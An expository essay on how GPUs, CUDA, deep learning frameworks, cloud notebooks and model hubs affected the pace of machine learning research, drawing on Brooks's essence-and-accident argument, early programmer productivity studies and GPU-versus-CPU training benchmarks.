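# How much earlier tools sped up machine learning research

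## The tools and what counts as progress

Machine learning is the branch of computer science that builds programs by fitting them to examples rather than by writing out rules. Between about 2007 and 2020, its researchers gained graphics processors that could do their arithmetic, software that calculated derivatives automatically, computers they could rent by the hour or use free in a web browser, and websites full of models that other people had already trained. Few people doubt that these tools saved time, but it is harder to establish how much they saved and whether the field then advanced any faster. The question matters now because the makers of AI coding assistants offer researchers a similar saving.

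### How a neural network learns

Most of the research concerns neural networks. A neural network is a long formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training adjusts these numbers in a loop until the network's outputs fit the examples. In the forward pass, the computer runs a few examples through the network and measures the error as a single number, the loss. It then computes the gradient, a list of how much the loss would change if each weight rose slightly on its own. The update moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.

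A network with one weight is enough to show the arithmetic of training. The network computes *w* × *x*, with *w* = 3, and the training example pairs the input 2 with the correct output 10. The forward pass gives 6, so the error is 4 and the squared error is 16. The gradient of the squared error with respect to *w* is 2 × (6 − 10) × 2 = −16, which is negative, so *w* should increase. With a step size of 0.1, the update raises *w* from 3 to 4.6, the next forward pass gives 9.2, and the squared error drops to 0.64. Training a real network repeats these steps for millions of weights over millions of examples.

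That put two burdens on researchers in the 2000s. One was the amount of arithmetic. Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009) wrote in *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors* that training could take weeks on a single conventional processor, so researchers built smaller models or used only part of their data. The four published models they looked up had between 1.6 and 3.8 million parameters, while they wanted models with 100 million.

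The other burden was deriving gradients. A network applies functions one after another, so its gradient comes from the chain rule. If *C*(*x*) = *f*(*g*(*x*)), then the derivative of *C* is the derivative of *f* with respect to *g* times the derivative of *g* with respect to *x*. Backpropagation applies this rule backward from the loss to the weights. Without software for it, a researcher derived each expression on paper, coded it, checked for sign errors, and repeated much of this work after changing the network's design.

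### The tools and their dates

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip designed to draw images by running thousands of small calculations side by side. Neural network arithmetic can be split up in the same way. Programmers who first used GPUs for other work had to go through programming interfaces built for graphics, and the difficulties of doing so "are legend", according to Nickolls, Buck and colleagues (2008) in *Scalable Parallel Programming with CUDA*. CUDA, a small extension of the C language from the chipmaker NVIDIA, let programmers avoid those interfaces. They write an ordinary function for one thread of work and launch it across as many threads as the problem needs. In its launch announcement, NVIDIA (2007) named oil and gas exploration, bioscience and financial modeling as suitable uses.

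Researchers using CUDA still had to work out the gradients themselves. A framework is a software library that combines ready-made GPU operations with automatic differentiation, which computes the exact gradients of a program. In Theano, an early framework from the University of Montréal, most operations carry a rule for their own derivative, and the library works backward through the calculation, chaining the rules together. The same code could run on an ordinary processor or a GPU after a change to one configuration setting (Al-Rfou, Alain and colleagues, 2016, *Theano*). Caffe, from Berkeley, let users describe a network separately from the code that executed it, and came with a collection of reference models (Jia, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2014, *Caffe*).

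Theano and Google's TensorFlow both had the user define the whole calculation first and run it afterward. PyTorch runs each line as it comes, so print statements and standard debuggers work as in any Python program. Paszke, Lerer and colleagues (2019) wrote in *PyTorch* that giving up 10% of running speed for a much simpler tool was acceptable but giving up 100% was not. They were willing to use somewhat more machine time to save researchers' time. Facebook, which launched PyTorch, credited its popularity among researchers to how well it suited rapid experimentation.

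All this assumes the researcher has a GPU. Before the cloud, research groups bought their own machines or queued for a university cluster. Cloud providers rent out computers in their data centers, called instances, by the hour or the second. A hosted notebook is a web page that mixes text with code that runs on the provider's machine. The best known is Google's Colaboratory, or Colab. Users don't have to install drivers or libraries, and TensorFlow's *Colab* (2018) told newcomers they could switch to a GPU from a menu. The service is free but has limits, and according to Google's *Colaboratory Frequently asked questions* it gives priority to people who are actively programming. Colab was previously an internal Google tool, and Nextgov's *Nerds Rejoice* (2017) reported that outsiders at first had to apply before they could run code on Google's machines.

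A checkpoint is a file holding a network's weights at some point in training. Its original purpose was recovery. *TensorFlow* (Abadi, Agarwal and colleagues, 2015) describes saving the weights every so many steps so that a long run can resume after a machine fails. The same file also lets other people use the finished network, or continue training it on a smaller dataset, without repeating the original run. Hugging Face's *huggingface_hub v1.0* (2025) describes a time when pretrained models sat on local machines or circulated through broken Google Drive links. In response, the company built a model hub, a website and library from which anyone can download a checkpoint and run it with a few lines of code.

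| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 2007 | NVIDIA releases a public beta of CUDA and its C compiler |
| 2008 | Development of Theano begins, by the account of Al-Rfou and colleagues |
| 2014 | Jia and colleagues describe Caffe |
| November 2015 | Google releases TensorFlow as open source |
| Early 2017 | Facebook launches PyTorch |
| October 2017 | Google opens Colab to the public |
| Late 2020 | Hugging Face ships a stand-alone library for its model hub |

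### Algorithmic progress and effective compute

Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the training computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance. The research organization Epoch AI calls this software progress and calculates effective compute by multiplying the efficiency gain from better methods by the training computation actually used.

Suppose a model needs 1,000 units of computation to reach some test score. Three years later, better methods have cut this to 250 units, an efficiency gain of 4. If the laboratory's budget has meanwhile grown from 1,000 units to 5,000, its effective compute is 4 × 5,000 = 20,000 of the old units. This is a twentyfold rise, with a factor of 4 from methods and a factor of 5 from hardware and money.

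Cheaper arithmetic on GPUs counts directly toward the factor of 5, and could make models far better without any new ideas. Frameworks and model hubs must contribute mainly to the factor of 4, by helping people find better methods sooner. GPUs may also help people find better methods, since faster runs allow more experiments, but that is a separate effect and needs its own evidence.

The definition counts better training data as a gain in method, which is why Epoch AI thinks "algorithmic progress" may be a misnomer. It estimates that the combined gain from methods and data has recently been several-fold a year or more. An innovation's efficiency gain can also vary with scale. In an experiment that Epoch AI cites, the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, needed 6.3 times less computation than an older design, the LSTM, at a training scale of 10<sup>15</sup> arithmetic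 operations, and 26 times less at 3 × 10<sup>16</sup>. Some measured progress may therefore come from applying a few good ideas at larger scale, without researchers having ideas any faster.

### From a faster task to faster progress

A tool acts first on a task. Its task speedup is how many times faster someone does one job, such as writing a training script, with the tool than without it. Several steps separate that number from algorithmic progress:

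task speedup → project time → research throughput → ideas that hold up → algorithmic progress

Research throughput is the number of experiments or projects that a researcher or group completes in a given time. The gain from a tool can shrink at each step between using it and making research progress.

If a project takes 100 days, 30 of them spent coding, a tool that doubles coding speed saves 15 days. The project then takes 85 days, so a task speedup of 2 gives a project speedup of about 1.18 (100 / 85). In general, if a task takes up a share *f* of the project and goes *s* times faster, the whole project goes 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*) times faster. This is known as Amdahl's law. Even if code appeared instantly, 70 days of reading, thinking, waiting for training runs and writing up would remain, for a speedup of 1.43. Part of that remaining work is what the software engineer Fred Brooks called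 essential complexity, difficulty that comes from the problem rather than the tools. The 15-day saving also assumes that the rest of the project has to wait for the coding. If a researcher writes the next script while a long training run occupies the only GPU, coding faster may only lengthen the wait for the GPU.

Shorter projects do not always lead to more projects. In 365 days of project work, the researcher could finish 4.3 projects instead of 3.65, but some of the freed time will go into teaching or polishing the paper. Some will go into more ambitious experiments. Faster hardware let a group repeat its old experiments many times or train a much larger model in the same time, and Raina and colleagues plainly wanted the larger model. A group that makes that choice has made real progress, even though it may not run any more experiments per month.

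More experiments also produce more false leads. A new method can beat the old one by luck or because its inventors tuned it more carefully, and the gain then vanishes when somebody else repeats the comparison. Many improvements also look good in small tests and fail in large ones, according to Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's language model GPT-4.5 and is quoted by Epoch AI. In the example, if we assume for illustration that half of the extra 0.64 projects a year actually happen and that one project in five yields an idea that holds up, the researcher goes from 0.73 sound ideas a year to 0.79. Doubling coding speed would then increase the supply of sound ideas by about 9%. The increase would be smaller if the researcher had already been picking the most promising projects, because the additional ones would be weaker.

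How much a sound idea contributes to progress also depends on whether its gains combine with those of other methods. Two methods that each cut training computation by 20% leave 64% of the original computation if they work independently, a 1.56-fold efficiency gain. If both remove the same waste, the second adds nothing and the gain stays at 1.25-fold. A method that nobody else adopts hardly shifts the field's trend.

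These calculations take the list of projects as given, so they may understate what tools do. According to Paszke and colleagues, automatic differentiation made it significantly easier to experiment with different approaches. One of their examples is the generative adversarial network, in which two networks train against each other, each with its own loss. The outline of the training procedure takes fewer than twenty lines in PyTorch. If no one would have attempted a project with hand-derived gradients, there is no time without the tool to compare against, and a speedup calculated from ordinary projects leaves that project out. The calculations also leave out some of the benefit of checkpoints, which save computation as well as working days.

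### Why the counterfactual is hard to know

Measuring a tool's effect on progress means comparing what happened with what would have happened without it. We can't observe how research would have gone in 2015 without GPU frameworks, for example. The best substitute would be a period in which one tool arrived and nothing else changed, but machine learning never had such a period.

The tools built on each other. Paszke and colleagues trace PyTorch to programming languages that handle whole arrays of numbers at once, automatic differentiation, the growth of free scientific software in Python, and cheap parallel hardware. Someone who moved from handwritten code to Theano got automatic gradients and GPU speed at the same time, so no record of that person's output can separate the effects of the two.

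Release dates are also less exact than they look on a timeline. Theano's developers began in 2008, but their first paper on it dates from 2010, going by the references in *Theano: new features and speed improvements* (2012). People used Hugging Face's hub before its stand-alone library existed. Researchers also kept using old tools after new ones came out. When PyTorch was a year old, its developers counted monthly mentions of each framework in papers on the preprint server arXiv. TensorFlow had 273, Keras (a simplified layer on top of other frameworks) 100, Caffe 94, PyTorch 72, and Theano, by then about a decade old, 53. With five frameworks in use at once, we can't cleanly compare research before and after a tool's release.

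Machine learning was also gaining money, data and people as its tools improved. PyTorch appeared in 87 submissions to the 2018 meeting of ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, and in 296 submissions to the 2019 meeting. Adoption was fast, but the conference itself was growing quickly, and the count doesn't measure whether anyone worked faster. A field can double its output by doubling its researchers, with no change in research productivity, meaning progress per unit of research effort. Early adopters also tend to be people who were already well funded or unusually keen, and they might have pulled ahead with the old tools.

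The data on AI models have the same gap. Epoch AI notes that records of existing models do not show what would have happened if, say, a developer had scaled up GPT-4 tenfold with the techniques of its day. Only an experiment could show that. Where experiments are impossible, researchers look for a natural experiment, which is an outside event such as a product launch that affected some people and not others, or for a trend break, which is a lasting change in the slope of a trend line at an identifiable date. Both work best when a tool reaches its users suddenly. If a tool spreads over five years, the slope changes so gradually that the influx of money and people over the same period could explain the change equally well.

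## Studies of programmers: how much earlier programming tools saved

Programmers went through similar changes long before machine learning researchers did. Compilers began to replace handwritten machine code in the late 1950s, and interactive terminals began to replace stacks of punched cards in the 1960s. A few people timed the work with and without the new tools. Their results are task speedups for writing and debugging programs, which are the first step in how a tool leads to research progress.

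### Brooks's argument that the savings run out

In *No Silver Bullet*, Brooks (1986), who had managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, predicted that no single development in technology or management would make programmers ten times as productive within a decade. He divided the difficulties of software into essence and accident. The essence is the set of interlocking concepts that make up a program, such as its data and algorithms, which someone has to specify, design and test in any language. Accidents are difficulties that currently accompany the work but aren't inherent in it, such as expressing the concepts in a programming language or fitting them into a machine's memory. A payroll program must apply the tax rules correctly however its author writes it, so the rules belong to the essence. Choosing which register of a 1950s computer should hold an employee's wage was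 an accident.

Brooks expected the essence of programming to stay hard for four reasons. Programmers merge similar parts of a program into one, so a larger program has more kinds of parts, not just more copies. Software has to fit arbitrary rules and interfaces that other people designed. Its users keep asking for changes. It also has no natural shape in space, so nobody can draw it the way an architect draws a floor plan.

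He thought the big past gains had all come from removing accidents. He wrote that most observers credited high-level languages with at least a fivefold gain in productivity, because programmers no longer had to think about registers and disks. Time-sharing, which lets many people use one computer at once from their own terminals, brought a smaller gain by sparing programmers long waits for results, during which they forgot the details of what they were doing. That gain was limited because people don't notice delays below about 100 milliseconds. He also listed unified environments such as Unix, whose standard file formats made it easy to use programs together, and which people thought had improved productivity by "integral factors".

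The prediction rests on simple arithmetic. The time a job takes is the sum, over its components, of how often each occurs multiplied by how long it lasts. If accidents take up a fraction *a* of the total, a tool that removes them all speeds up the job by a factor of 1 / (1 − *a*), which is Amdahl's law with an infinitely fast tool. If accidents are half the work, the job can get at most twice as fast. A tenfold gain requires them to be at least nine tenths of the work, and Brooks did not believe that they still were.

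The formula can also be used to estimate how much of the earlier work was accidental. If high-level languages made programmers five times as productive purely by removing accidental work, then that work must have taken up at least 80% of their time. A job that once took 100 hours now takes 20. If 10 of those 20 hours are still accidental, the next tool can at most double productivity, and only by removing all 10.

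The argument is weakest in its value for *a*, which Brooks estimated from experience and did not measure. His critics mostly objected to other parts of the argument. The computer scientist David Harel argued in 1992 that someone could have written the same essay in 1952, just before decades of large gains. Brooks replied that accidental difficulties really had dominated programming in the 1950s, so his arithmetic would have allowed for those gains.

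Brad Cox, a software developer, scanned the 1987 magazine printing of *No Silver Bullet* and added a note saying he had founded a company on his disagreement with its main conclusion. Cox wanted a market where programmers could buy reusable software components instead of writing them. He and Brooks were closer on this than the note suggests, since Brooks called buying software instead of building it the most radical solution and estimated that *n* copies in use multiply the developers' productivity by *n*. Someone who buys a program skips both the essential and the accidental work of writing it, so the 1 / (1 − *a*) ceiling does not apply. Shared libraries and pretrained checkpoints save work in the same way.

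In the 1995 edition of *The Mythical Man-Month*, Brooks kept his prediction. He now estimated that the accidental part was about half of the work or less, and pointed out that none of his critics had claimed it was nine tenths. On that estimate, a tool that eliminated all the accidental work could double productivity. He also accepted that measurement could settle what the share was.

### Fortran and the cost of coding

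The 1950s were the best case for a tool that removes difficulties arising from how programs are written rather than from the problem itself. IBM began its Fortran project in 1954 so that its next large computer, the 704, could translate formulas into machine instructions by itself. *The FORTRAN Automatic Coding System* (Backus, Beeber and colleagues, 1957) reported that about two-thirds of the cost of solving a scientific problem on a large computer went into preparing the problem, and that in many cases making a general plan was a small job compared with coding it. The team hoped to cut coding and debugging to less than a fifth of their previous level.

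Backus and colleagues give one detailed example, a programmer who took a one-day course, read some of the manual, and then wrote a program of 47 Fortran statements in four hours. The IBM 704 took six minutes to turn these into about 1,000 machine instructions. The first run gave wrong output, and the programmer traced the error to a single statement and fixed it. He estimated that coding the job by hand might have taken three days, plus an unknown amount of debugging. With eight-hour days, that is a speedup of about six in coding time. Across their first programs, Backus and colleagues put the ratio of hand-coding time to Fortran coding time at roughly 4 to 20, and it was highest for programs with complicated loops.

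These numbers are weak because the people who built Fortran chose the example, as they admitted, and the hand-coded time is a guess. Backus (1958), in *Automatic Programming*, reported better evidence from the Service Bureau Corporation, which wrote programs under contract and had kept careful records of programming time and of machine time spent on debugging. Each debugged instruction cost about a fourth as much with Fortran as with symbolic machine code, and the finished programs were about as long and ran at about the same speed. However, the records compare different jobs, and programmers may have picked Fortran for the formula-heavy work that suited it best.

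Backus also reported that, with symbolic code, programming and debugging usually made up half to three-quarters of the total cost of solving a problem. A fourfold speedup in that part therefore lowered the total cost only by a factor of 1.6 to 2.3, even in the decade when accidental difficulties made up the largest share of the work.

Cost records also leave out work that nobody would have started without the new tool. Fortran's early users included people writing a chess program and a program that proved theorems in geometry. Some of them told Backus that their task would be virtually impossible if they also had to deal with machine code. An average speedup doesn't count such projects, or research that nobody would have attempted if they had to derive gradients by hand.

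### Waiting for the computer

Before time-sharing, programmers used batch processing, handing in a job and coming back later for the output. In the 1960s, computing managers argued with almost no data over whether interactive access was worth its extra cost. Sackman, Erikson and Grant (1966), in *Exploratory Experimental Studies Comparing Online and Offline Programing Performance*, reported what they believed were the first controlled measurements of programmers at work.

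Twelve programmers, who averaged seven years' experience, each debugged two programs. One, called Algebra, interpreted equations that a user typed in, and the other found the only path through a maze of 20 by 20 cells. Each person debugged one program online, at a terminal, and the other offline, by giving the experimenters a written request and waiting two hours for the result. Everyone wrote the code for both programs offline, and timing started once the program compiled without serious errors, so the experiment measured only debugging.

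In a second experiment, nine trainees solved two classroom exercises. The offline condition was milder, because trainees had to log out after every run and wait for a free terminal, usually for a matter of minutes.

| Average debugging time per person | Online (hours) | Offline (hours) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced programmers, Algebra | 34.5 | 50.2 | 1.5 |
| Experienced programmers, maze | 4.0 | 12.3 | 3.1 |
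| Trainees, sorting routine | 0.71 | 4.7 | 6.6 |
| Trainees, cube puzzle | 9.2 | 13.6 | 1.5 |

Online work did better in all four comparisons, but the samples were tiny. For the experienced group, the difference in raw hours was not statistically significant. It was significant at the 2.5% level only after Sackman and colleagues rescaled the hours and adjusted for each person's coding skill. The trainees' difference reached only the 13% level.

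The offline hours also include time spent waiting. On the maze the gap was 8.3 hours, or about four two-hour waits, so waiting alone could explain it. A programmer who had other work to do during the waits would have lost less time. The trainees' results are harder to explain by waiting, because they lost far more time than they spent queuing. That fits Brooks's view that an interruption makes people lose their grasp of the program, but nine trainees are too few to establish it.

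The effect on machine time was unclear. The experienced programmers used more machine time online than offline, for example 1,266 seconds against 907 on Algebra, though this difference was not significant. The trainees used less online. Sackman and colleagues suggested that some of the experienced programmers might have been using machine time on trial and error to save their own time. If so, easier access to a computer can increase how much computing people want.

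Butler Lampson, a computer scientist then at Berkeley who was himself building time-sharing systems, objected in *A Critique of "An Exploratory Investigation of Programmer Performance"* that the online system was a bad one. To change one line of a program, users had to recompile all of it, which took 10 to 15 minutes at the terminal. Lampson estimated that a well-designed interactive system would need about 10 seconds. He regarded the factor of two that he took from the first experiment as only a hint of the gain possible with better time-sharing systems.

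### Differences between programmers

The experiment became famous for the differences it found between programmers, which were far larger than any effect of online access. The slowest programmer took 170 hours to debug the Algebra program and the fastest took 6, a ratio of 28 to 1. On the maze program the ratio was 26 to 1. According to the blog Shape of Code, the claim spread after the 1968 journal version by Sackman and colleagues brought these results to a wide readership.

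Prechelt (1999), in *The 28:1 Grant/Sackman legend is misleading*, called the 28:1 ratio incorrect as well as misleading. The ratio compares the slowest person with the fastest, and it mixes people working online with people working offline. Dickey, in *Programmer variability*, listed authors who had misinterpreted the experiment, the most recent of whom reported differences of between 25:1 and 30:1. He also cited a more cautious writer who pointed out that the experiment checked only whether a program passed its test cases, not how good the program was.

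One slow person could also have decided the comparison between online and offline work. The 170-hour programmer must have worked offline, because the online times vary too little to include a time that long. Without that person, the offline average for the other five drops from 50.2 hours to about 26, which is less than the online average of 34.5. Dropping the worst case from only one side is not a fair comparison, but it shows how much the Algebra result depends on one person. Any study of a tool that makes people 1.5 times faster has the same problem unless it has many participants or times the same people repeatedly.

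### Scripting languages

A larger comparison, *An Empirical Comparison of Seven Programming Languages* (Prechelt, 2000), collected 80 versions of a single program. The program had to turn telephone numbers into sequences of words from a 73,113-word dictionary, using a fixed table that matched letters to digits. Some programmers used C, C++ or Java, in which they declare the type of each variable and compile the code before running it. Others used the scripting languages Perl, Python, Rexx and Tcl, which require little of this. The median working time was 3.1 hours for the scripting-language versions and 10.0 hours for the others.

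The threefold gap is probably too large. The experimenters timed the C, C++ and Java programmers, who were master's students. The script programmers were volunteers from internet newsgroups who reported their own hours, and one of them had read the task two weeks before starting to code. The students also had to pass an acceptance test, while the volunteers received sample data to test with. Prechelt checked the volunteers' reported hours against a rule of thumb that programmers write about the same number of lines per hour in any language. The hours were mostly consistent with the rule, and he estimated that the scripting languages had about a twofold advantage on this one problem.

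The scripts were also less than half as long as most of the other programs. Most script programmers stored the dictionary in an associative array, a lookup table built into their language that handled the searching. The C, C++ and Java programmers mostly built a search tree by hand or tested a tenth of the dictionary for each digit. Java and C++ had lookup tables in their libraries, but none of those programmers used them. This is hard to reconcile with Brooks's division, because choosing a data structure is design, which he counted as essence, yet the language influenced which design people thought of. A tool may therefore change which designs its users try, as well as how fast they type them in.

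The scripts ran more slowly, taking about five to ten times as long as the C and C++ programs to load the dictionary. This hardly matters for a program that runs a few times, but it would matter for training a neural network, which is why frameworks used from Python leave the heavy arithmetic to fast, prebuilt operations.

Prechelt also measured differences between programmers using a ratio that a single outlier can't distort, the median time of the slower half of each group divided by the median time of the faster half. For working time, this ratio ranged from 1.5 in C to 3.2 in Perl. Across everything he measured, programmers using the same language differed on average at least as much as the languages did.

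### Commercial projects and long-run productivity

Large commercial projects involve customers, meetings and maintenance, which toy programs lack. The software engineer Barry Boehm developed a model called COCOMO to estimate how much labor such projects need. It starts from the program's size in lines of code and multiplies by factors for the people, the product and the tools. In the USC Center for Software Engineering's *COCOMO II Model Definition Manual* (2000), the factor for tools ranges from 1.17, for a team that can only edit, code and debug, to 0.78, for a team with mature tools well integrated into its way of working. In the model, the first team needs 1.5 times as much labor as the second for the same program, so the best tools remove about a third of the work.

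Other factors in the model have a wider range than the one for tools. Programmers' capability goes from 1.34 to 0.76, a ratio of about 1.8. Product complexity, the factor closest to what Brooks called essence, goes from 0.73 to 1.74, a ratio of 2.4. The modelers combined a fit to past projects with expert judgment, so these numbers reflect what experienced managers believed as well as what happened. The model also takes the number of lines as given. If a language lets a team write half as many lines, that reduces the program's size in the model but doesn't change the factor for tools, so the 1.5 leaves out the kind of gain that Fortran brought.

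The same difficulty makes it hard to track software productivity over decades, which would be the natural test of Brooks's prediction. If people write about as many lines per hour in every language, lines per hour stay flat while languages improve. Backus found that one Fortran statement produced seven machine instructions on average, and counting lines would have missed all of that gain. Counting features instead avoids this problem, but the features customers expect also change, so a payroll system from 1960 is not the same product as one from 1995.

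The better-supported speedups are generally between about 1.5 and 4 times, and they apply to coding, to debugging or to a single small program. The tasks also had settled goals. Sackman and colleagues gave their programmers the problem and a standard set of test inputs, and Prechelt told his exactly which output was correct. A commercial team has a customer who can at least reject the product. Researchers often have to work out what the goal should be and how to tell whether they have reached it, and none of these studies timed that work.

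### Accident and essence in machine learning research

To run on eight GPUs instead of one, a training script has to split each batch of examples into eight equal shares, send one to each GPU, average the eight resulting gradients, and apply the same update to every copy of the network. It must also let only one copy write the checkpoint file. For most networks the averaged gradient equals the one a single GPU would have computed from the whole batch, apart from rounding, so the researcher can check the new script by comparing its loss with the old one's. This work is almost entirely accident in Brooks's sense, and a library can take over nearly all of it. If the researcher also makes the batches eight times larger to keep the GPUs busy, deciding whether to change the step size is essential work, because the choice can affect what the network learns.

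Now suppose the same researcher wants to know if a new kind of layer beats the standard one. Coding the layer may take an afternoon, since a framework now supplies the gradients that people used to derive by hand. Most of the difficulty comes afterward. The researcher has to choose the data, the size of the network, the number of repeat runs and the smallest improvement worth believing. Above all, the researcher has to tune the old layer as carefully as the new one. Someone who tries 50 settings for the new layer and 5 for the old one may see the new layer win through the extra tuning alone, and would then reach the wrong conclusion even though the code ran correctly.

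Waiting for training runs falls somewhere between Brooks's accidental and essential difficulties. He counted lack of machine time as accidental, and a faster GPU shortens the wait without changing the research question. But it doesn't reduce the number of runs needed for a fair comparison, which depends on how small the expected improvement is and how much results vary from run to run.

Suppose, for illustration, that the move to eight GPUs takes ten days, nine of them accidental, and that testing the layer takes thirty days, with three spent coding, twelve waiting for runs, and fifteen planning the comparison and interpreting the results. A tool that eliminated the accidental work would make the move ten times faster, a gain Brooks thought unlikely for software as a whole. Instant coding would make the layer project only 1.11 times faster (30 / 27). If the runs also finished instantly, it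 would be twice as fast. Any further speedup would require a tool that helps with the other fifteen days. Brooks did not expect artificial intelligence to be such a tool, but he was judging the rule-based expert systems of 1986.

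## Benchmarks: how much GPUs shortened training

GPUs shorten training runs, and this saving is easier to measure than most because researchers can train the same network on a GPU and on a conventional processor (CPU) and compare the times. Published speedups from the early years range from about 5 times to more than 70 times. Much of that variation comes from the CPU baseline, because a slow chip or inefficient code inflates the speedup.

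### Why matrix arithmetic suits a GPU

In the simplest kind of network layer, each output is a weighted sum of all the inputs, so a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs needs a million multiplications. No output depends on any other, so a thousand threads can compute one each at the same time. Researchers usually process examples in batches, which means multiplying two matrices. Multiplying two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices takes a billion multiplications on only two million numbers, so the chip uses each number a thousand times. Fetching data from memory is slow, and this reuse lets a chip keep hundreds of arithmetic units busy.

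A CPU core is built to finish one task quickly. It predicts which way a program will branch, reorders instructions, and keeps recent data in large caches. A GPU gives up most of this to do more arithmetic. The NVIDIA GTX 280, used in several early benchmarks, has 240 simple cores. When one thread has to wait for memory, another runs in its place. This design also does more work for the same power. In an example from the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), 16 GPU cores running at a quarter of the speed of one fast CPU core draw the same total power as that core and do four times as much work.

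But the GPU has its own memory, and copying data into it takes time. When Raina and colleagues multiplied a single pair of 1,000 × 1,000 matrices, copying data to and from the GPU took most of the 20 milliseconds. They avoided this delay by keeping all the network's weights on the GPU throughout training and sending the examples over in large chunks.

### Writing GPU code by hand

*Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, 2010) reports that a few groups ran neural networks through graphics interfaces before CUDA, but with modest speedups. Even with CUDA, programmers had to adapt their programs to the GPU.

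Cireşan had to adapt his code for that project closely to the GPU. He needed separate GPU functions for the forward pass, the backward pass, the weight updates and part of the image processing. The backward pass uses the weight matrix in a different order from the forward pass, and reading GPU memory out of order is slow. He therefore had each group of threads copy a 32 × 32 patch of weights into a small, fast memory and work on it there. He spaced the rows 33 apart instead of 32 so that threads would not collide when reading. Nearly all of this is accidental complexity in Brooks's sense, because it has nothing to do with recognizing digits.

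Libraries gradually took over this programming work. NVIDIA's cuBLAS provides fast matrix routines, and its cuDNN provides fast versions of common neural network operations such as convolution, which slides a small filter across an image. Alex Krizhevsky's code for the image classifier AlexNet, released as cuda-convnet, was the industry standard for several years, according to *Dive into Deep Learning*. *FireCaffe* (Iandola, Ashraf and colleagues, 2015) reported that cuDNN and similar libraries ran close to the theoretical peak of the hardware by 2015. Researchers who used these libraries got the speed of expert-written code without the effort of writing it. The benchmarks count only running time, so they leave out the weeks of programming that a library saved.

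### The early speedups

Raina and colleagues timed a restricted Boltzmann machine, a two-layer network that learns patterns from unlabeled data. They compared a GTX 280 with a dual-core 3.16 GHz CPU, and they took some care over the CPU side. They tried two highly optimized matrix libraries and reported the faster one, Goto BLAS. For each million training examples, the times were:

| Parameters (millions) | CPU, two cores (seconds) | GPU (seconds) | Speedup |
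|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 497 | 38.6 | 12.9 |
| 4.2 | 2,987 | 184 | 16.2 |
| 37 | 93,586 | 1,376 | 68.0 |
| 45 | 125,381 | 1,726 | 72.6 |

The speedups rose mainly because the CPU slowed down, though Raina and colleagues credited the GPU's efficiency on large matrices. Between the second and third rows, the GPU's time per parameter fell by about 15%, while the CPU's rose 3.6-fold. It is unclear whether better code could have prevented the CPU's slowdown. Still, for the largest model, a million examples took the CPU more than a day and the GPU 29 minutes, and the researchers wanted to use tens of millions.

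Cireşan and colleagues trained plain networks with up to 12 million weights on MNIST, a standard set of 60,000 handwritten digits for training and 10,000 for testing. The forward and backward passes ran 40 times faster on a GTX 280 GPU than on a quad-core CPU. Their best network trained for 114.5 hours and misread 35 of the 10,000 test digits, against 39 for the best earlier method. The same run would have taken roughly half a year on the CPU. The training algorithm was decades old, and Cireşan and colleagues suggested that progress in hardware might matter more than advances in algorithms and software.

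The training run that drew the most attention produced AlexNet, which won the ImageNet contest in 2012. Programs in the contest sort photographs into 1,000 categories. The correct category was missing from AlexNet's top five guesses for 15.3% of the test images, against 26.2% for the runner-up. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton reported in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* that training one network took five to six days on two GTX 580 cards. They wrote that large convolutional networks had been "prohibitively expensive" to apply to high-resolution images on this scale, but they did not time one on a CPU. The winning entry averaged the predictions of seven networks, so it needed several such runs.

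### What happens when the CPU code is good

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2010) at Intel tested the large speedups claimed for GPUs in many fields. In *Debunking the 100X GPU vs. CPU Myth*, they optimized 14 common computations, including matrix multiplication, convolution and sorting, for both GPUs and CPUs. They compared the GTX 280, the GPU that Raina and Cireşan used, with a four-core Intel Core i7. The GPU was 2.5 times faster on average. It was 3.9 times faster at matrix multiplication and 2.8 times faster at convolution, the two operations that matter most for neural networks, but slower than the CPU at sorting.

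Lee and colleagues used standard CPU optimizations. They spread the work over all four cores, arranged the data so that the CPU could find it in its caches, and used vector instructions, which apply one operation to several numbers at once. For one simulation of fluid flow, an earlier publication had claimed that a GPU was 114 times faster than a CPU, but it was 5 times faster than the optimized CPU code.

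Intel sells CPUs, so it had an interest in the result. However, Lee and colleagues left out the time for copying data to the card, an omission that favors the GPU, and their numbers agree with the chips' specifications. At its theoretical peak, the GTX 280 does about nine times as much arithmetic per second as the Core i7, and it reads memory four to five times as fast. When a GPU runs 40 or 100 times as fast as a comparable CPU at ordinary arithmetic, the CPU program probably leaves most of the CPU idle.

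Poorly tuned CPU code may explain part of the 40-fold speedup on handwritten digits. Cireşan and colleagues don't say how well they tuned theirs, but they mention that vector instructions could make it at most four times faster, which suggests they hadn't used them. If the code also ran on only one of the four cores, perfect tuning would have made it 16 times faster and cut the GPU's lead to 2.5 times. Perfect tuning is unrealistic, and Cireşan and colleagues remarked that spreading the work over several cores isn't easy, so a fair comparison would probably put the speedup between 2.5 and 40 times.

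In *Caffe con Troll*, Hadjis, Abuzaid and colleagues (2015) later timed AlexNet on rented Amazon machines, comparing a GPU with both unoptimized and optimized CPU code. With the CPU code that came with the framework Caffe, the GPU was about eight times faster than an eight-core machine. They then rewrote the CPU code, mainly so that it processed images in batches instead of one at a time. This made it 4.5 times faster and cut the GPU's lead to 1.86 times, almost exactly the ratio between the chips' peak speeds. A 16-core machine running the new code matched the GPU.

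| Task | GPU | CPU baseline | GPU speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted Boltzmann machines (2009) | GTX 280 | Two cores, tuned matrix library | 12.9 to 72.6 |
| Plain networks for digits (2010) | GTX 280 | Four-core chip, tuning not described | 40 |
| Matrix multiplication alone (2010) | GTX 280 | Four cores, tuned | 3.9 |
| AlexNet (2015) | Amazon cloud GPU | Eight cores, standard Caffe | About 8 |
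| AlexNet (2015) | Amazon cloud GPU | Eight cores, rewritten Caffe | 1.86 |
| AlexNet (2015) | Amazon cloud GPU | 16 cores, rewritten Caffe | About 1 |

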